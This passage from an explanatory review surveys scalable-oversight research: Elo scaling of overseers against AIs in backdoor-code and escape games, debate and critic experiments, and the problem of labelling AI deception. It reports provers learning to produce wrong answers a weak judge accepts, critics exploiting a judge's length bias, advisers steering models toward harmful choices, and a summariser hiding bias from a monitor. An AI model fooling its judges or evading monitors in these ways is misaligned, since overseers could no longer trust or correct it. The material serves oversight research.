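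Another test sorted attacks by how elaborate they were. Elaborate attacks, such as building a false story over several steps, were often easier to detect than a simple breach of a budget, because they left more traces. A modeller should therefore not assume that a more complicated lie is harder to catch.

### How the odds change with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as both sides become more capable. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat it, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is E₁ and the other AI's is E₂, the overseer should win with probability

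1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, one rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once it plays perfectly. A gap of 400 points in general ability can therefore mean a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

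| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | Judges improved, debaters hardly changed | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
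| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improved, escaping AIs hardly changed | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from the fitted lines, assuming that the overseer can work in stages, with a trusted AI checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The rates fall further when the AI at the top is stronger. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge choosing between two sides would be right half the time by guessing, so the games are not directly comparable.

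A stronger prover can win more often without being better at avoiding detection. In the backdoor game, more capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and today's are far more capable. Extending the lines to them assumes that the trends continued.

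### Training the prover and its critic

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained provers to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the training also made the solutions easier to check for people with limited time. This was early evidence that a small AI could stand in for a human checker during training. But in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that such training aims at clear reasoning rather than true conclusions.

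Training one model to give solutions that are both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate. This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) instead uses one model to solve the problem and trains another to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solutions became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy, but the paper does not measure the effect on human readers.

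A stronger test of oversight is to train a prover against a judge for a long time and see whether it learns to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The prover was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The prover earned a reward when the judge accepted its answer. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

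Without a critic, the judge's rewards rose while the prover's accuracy fell, because the prover learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The prover's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

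The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting criticisms to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its objections. The debate theorems assume that the judge follows its procedure correctly, so they do not cover a judge swayed by length.

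### Judges helped by critics and debaters

An opponent's value should depend on whether it can find errors the judge would miss. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles with five pairs of language models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed answers and criticised them, and the weaker one judged. The critic could agree with the answer.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judges did less of their own checking when they had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement. Five pairs is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern from an overseer who relies on its opponent.

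In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AIs work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. The halving debate narrows a dispute in a similar way, but its two AIs are opponents.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied human judges who began with their own opinions. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person picked the statement they thought was true, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

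| What the person saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one answer and taking questions | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgement, while advice from a single adviser did not. Part of this difference arose because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. Accuracy after the debate was still modest, although people who were very sure of their verdict were right about 75% of the time.

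The results for AI judges were mixed. With no belief planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. When a panel consisted of three copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 26% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 18% of the time.

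Debaters can also exploit human biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people sided in 121 of 196 trials (62%) with the debater who used an argument designed to trigger a bias. They were susceptible regardless of the kind of evidence they said they had relied on.

Giving people more time and advice may not help either. In Recchia and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done about as well by trusting it as by researching its answers. Participants who also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

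### Harmful advice that models can recognise

An overseer may be able to recognise a bad claim and still act on it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing a good offer among scams, and picking the code change that fixes a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised them. It had the best answer to each task, and sometimes had instructions to steer the other models away from that answer.

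Without advice, the models succeeded at about 70% of the tasks. Malicious advice lowered this by 41 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 20.

Yet the language models could tell malicious advice from good. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for good advice. Because they could identify bad advice when asked, Soysal's model implies that they often knew it was bad. A modeller who considered only what they knew would wrongly predict that they would reject it, so predicting what an overseer will do also requires knowing which questions it asks itself.

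Robinson and colleagues therefore made the models evaluate each suggestion. One copy of the model extracted the suggested action, a second rated that action without seeing the adviser's message, and a third chose an action with no advice. A formula then weighed the suggestion against the independent choice, giving the adviser less weight after poor ratings. This raised success under malicious advice by 36 points, compared with 18 for a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. However, the models also made less use of good advice, and their success with it fell by 17 points. The study used only 24 tasks, four of them about websites, so results for a single model on one kind of task are very uncertain.

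### Deciding whether an AI lied

Many of these experiments need examples of an AI lying, but it is hard to be sure that an AI has lied. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

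Some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any thought about what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. Smith and colleagues discuss an AI that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The AI learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation, such as what the AI believes about the monitor, and see whether it adapts.

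Prompts cause further problems. An AI told to act as a liar may be playing a role, with no aim of misleading anyone. A prompt can also change what the AI believes, so an AI that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be honestly reporting a new belief.

These doubts affect the experiments differently. The prover that faced Haiku could see the right answer, so it had reason to think its claim was false, but it had been told to defend that claim. The agents in the FormalJudge tests were not told to deceive. Some may have ignored a broken tool through carelessness, as a weak model might, and they would still count as deceptive.

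The definition of a detectable lie ignores what the AI believed, because researchers only need to know which claims are false to measure how many of them an overseer catches. The AI's motives matter when researchers use the result to predict what will happen with a real liar, because motives affect which false claims the AI makes and how it defends them. A prompted liar argues as well as it can with the skills it already has, while a trained one may have had thousands of attempts to learn what its judge overlooks. Kenton and colleagues' critic, for example, learned that length helped without anyone suggesting it. The same researchers found that training could override prompts meant to make the AIs misaligned. A low success rate for prompted liars is therefore weak evidence about trained ones.

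Smith and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the labelling problem. Looking for statements the AI believes to be false avoids the question of intent, but still requires finding out what the AI believes. Reading the AI's written reasoning works for the models they studied, but may not work for later ones.

### Predictions with and without a test

The experiments have tested some of the theory's predictions but not others.

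| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An opponent helps if it can find errors the judge would miss | Supported in five pairs of language models |
| Training against an opponent keeps a weaker judge reliable | Supported for maths, with a limit on the length of criticisms |
| Leaving deductions to a solver makes the agent's ability matter less | Supported for one family of models, with labels that favour the method |
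| A false claim's chance of passing shrinks by a fixed factor with each check | Not tested in the experiments on lying provers |
| A more capable prover gains nothing against random checks | Proved for ideal checkers, not tested on people |
| Prover-estimator debate removes the advantage of obfuscated arguments | Not tested, since Guan and Hou's experiment did not include such arguments |
| A person's budget of time and memory predicts which of an AI's lies they miss | Not tested |

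Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill some of these gaps. People would review the same claims in one of three ways: with a single thorough check, with small checks on a fixed set of evidence, or with small checks on evidence they ask the AI for. Everyone would have the same tools and total time. Comparing the first two groups would show whether splitting up the work helps, and comparing the last two would show whether questioning the AI adds anything. The researchers would also record each check to tell whether a person missed an error because the evidence was incomplete or because the person misread it.

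Such an experiment could use the planted errors suggested earlier for measuring an overseer's limit, if the researchers also varied the number of checks and the capability of the AI that presents the list.
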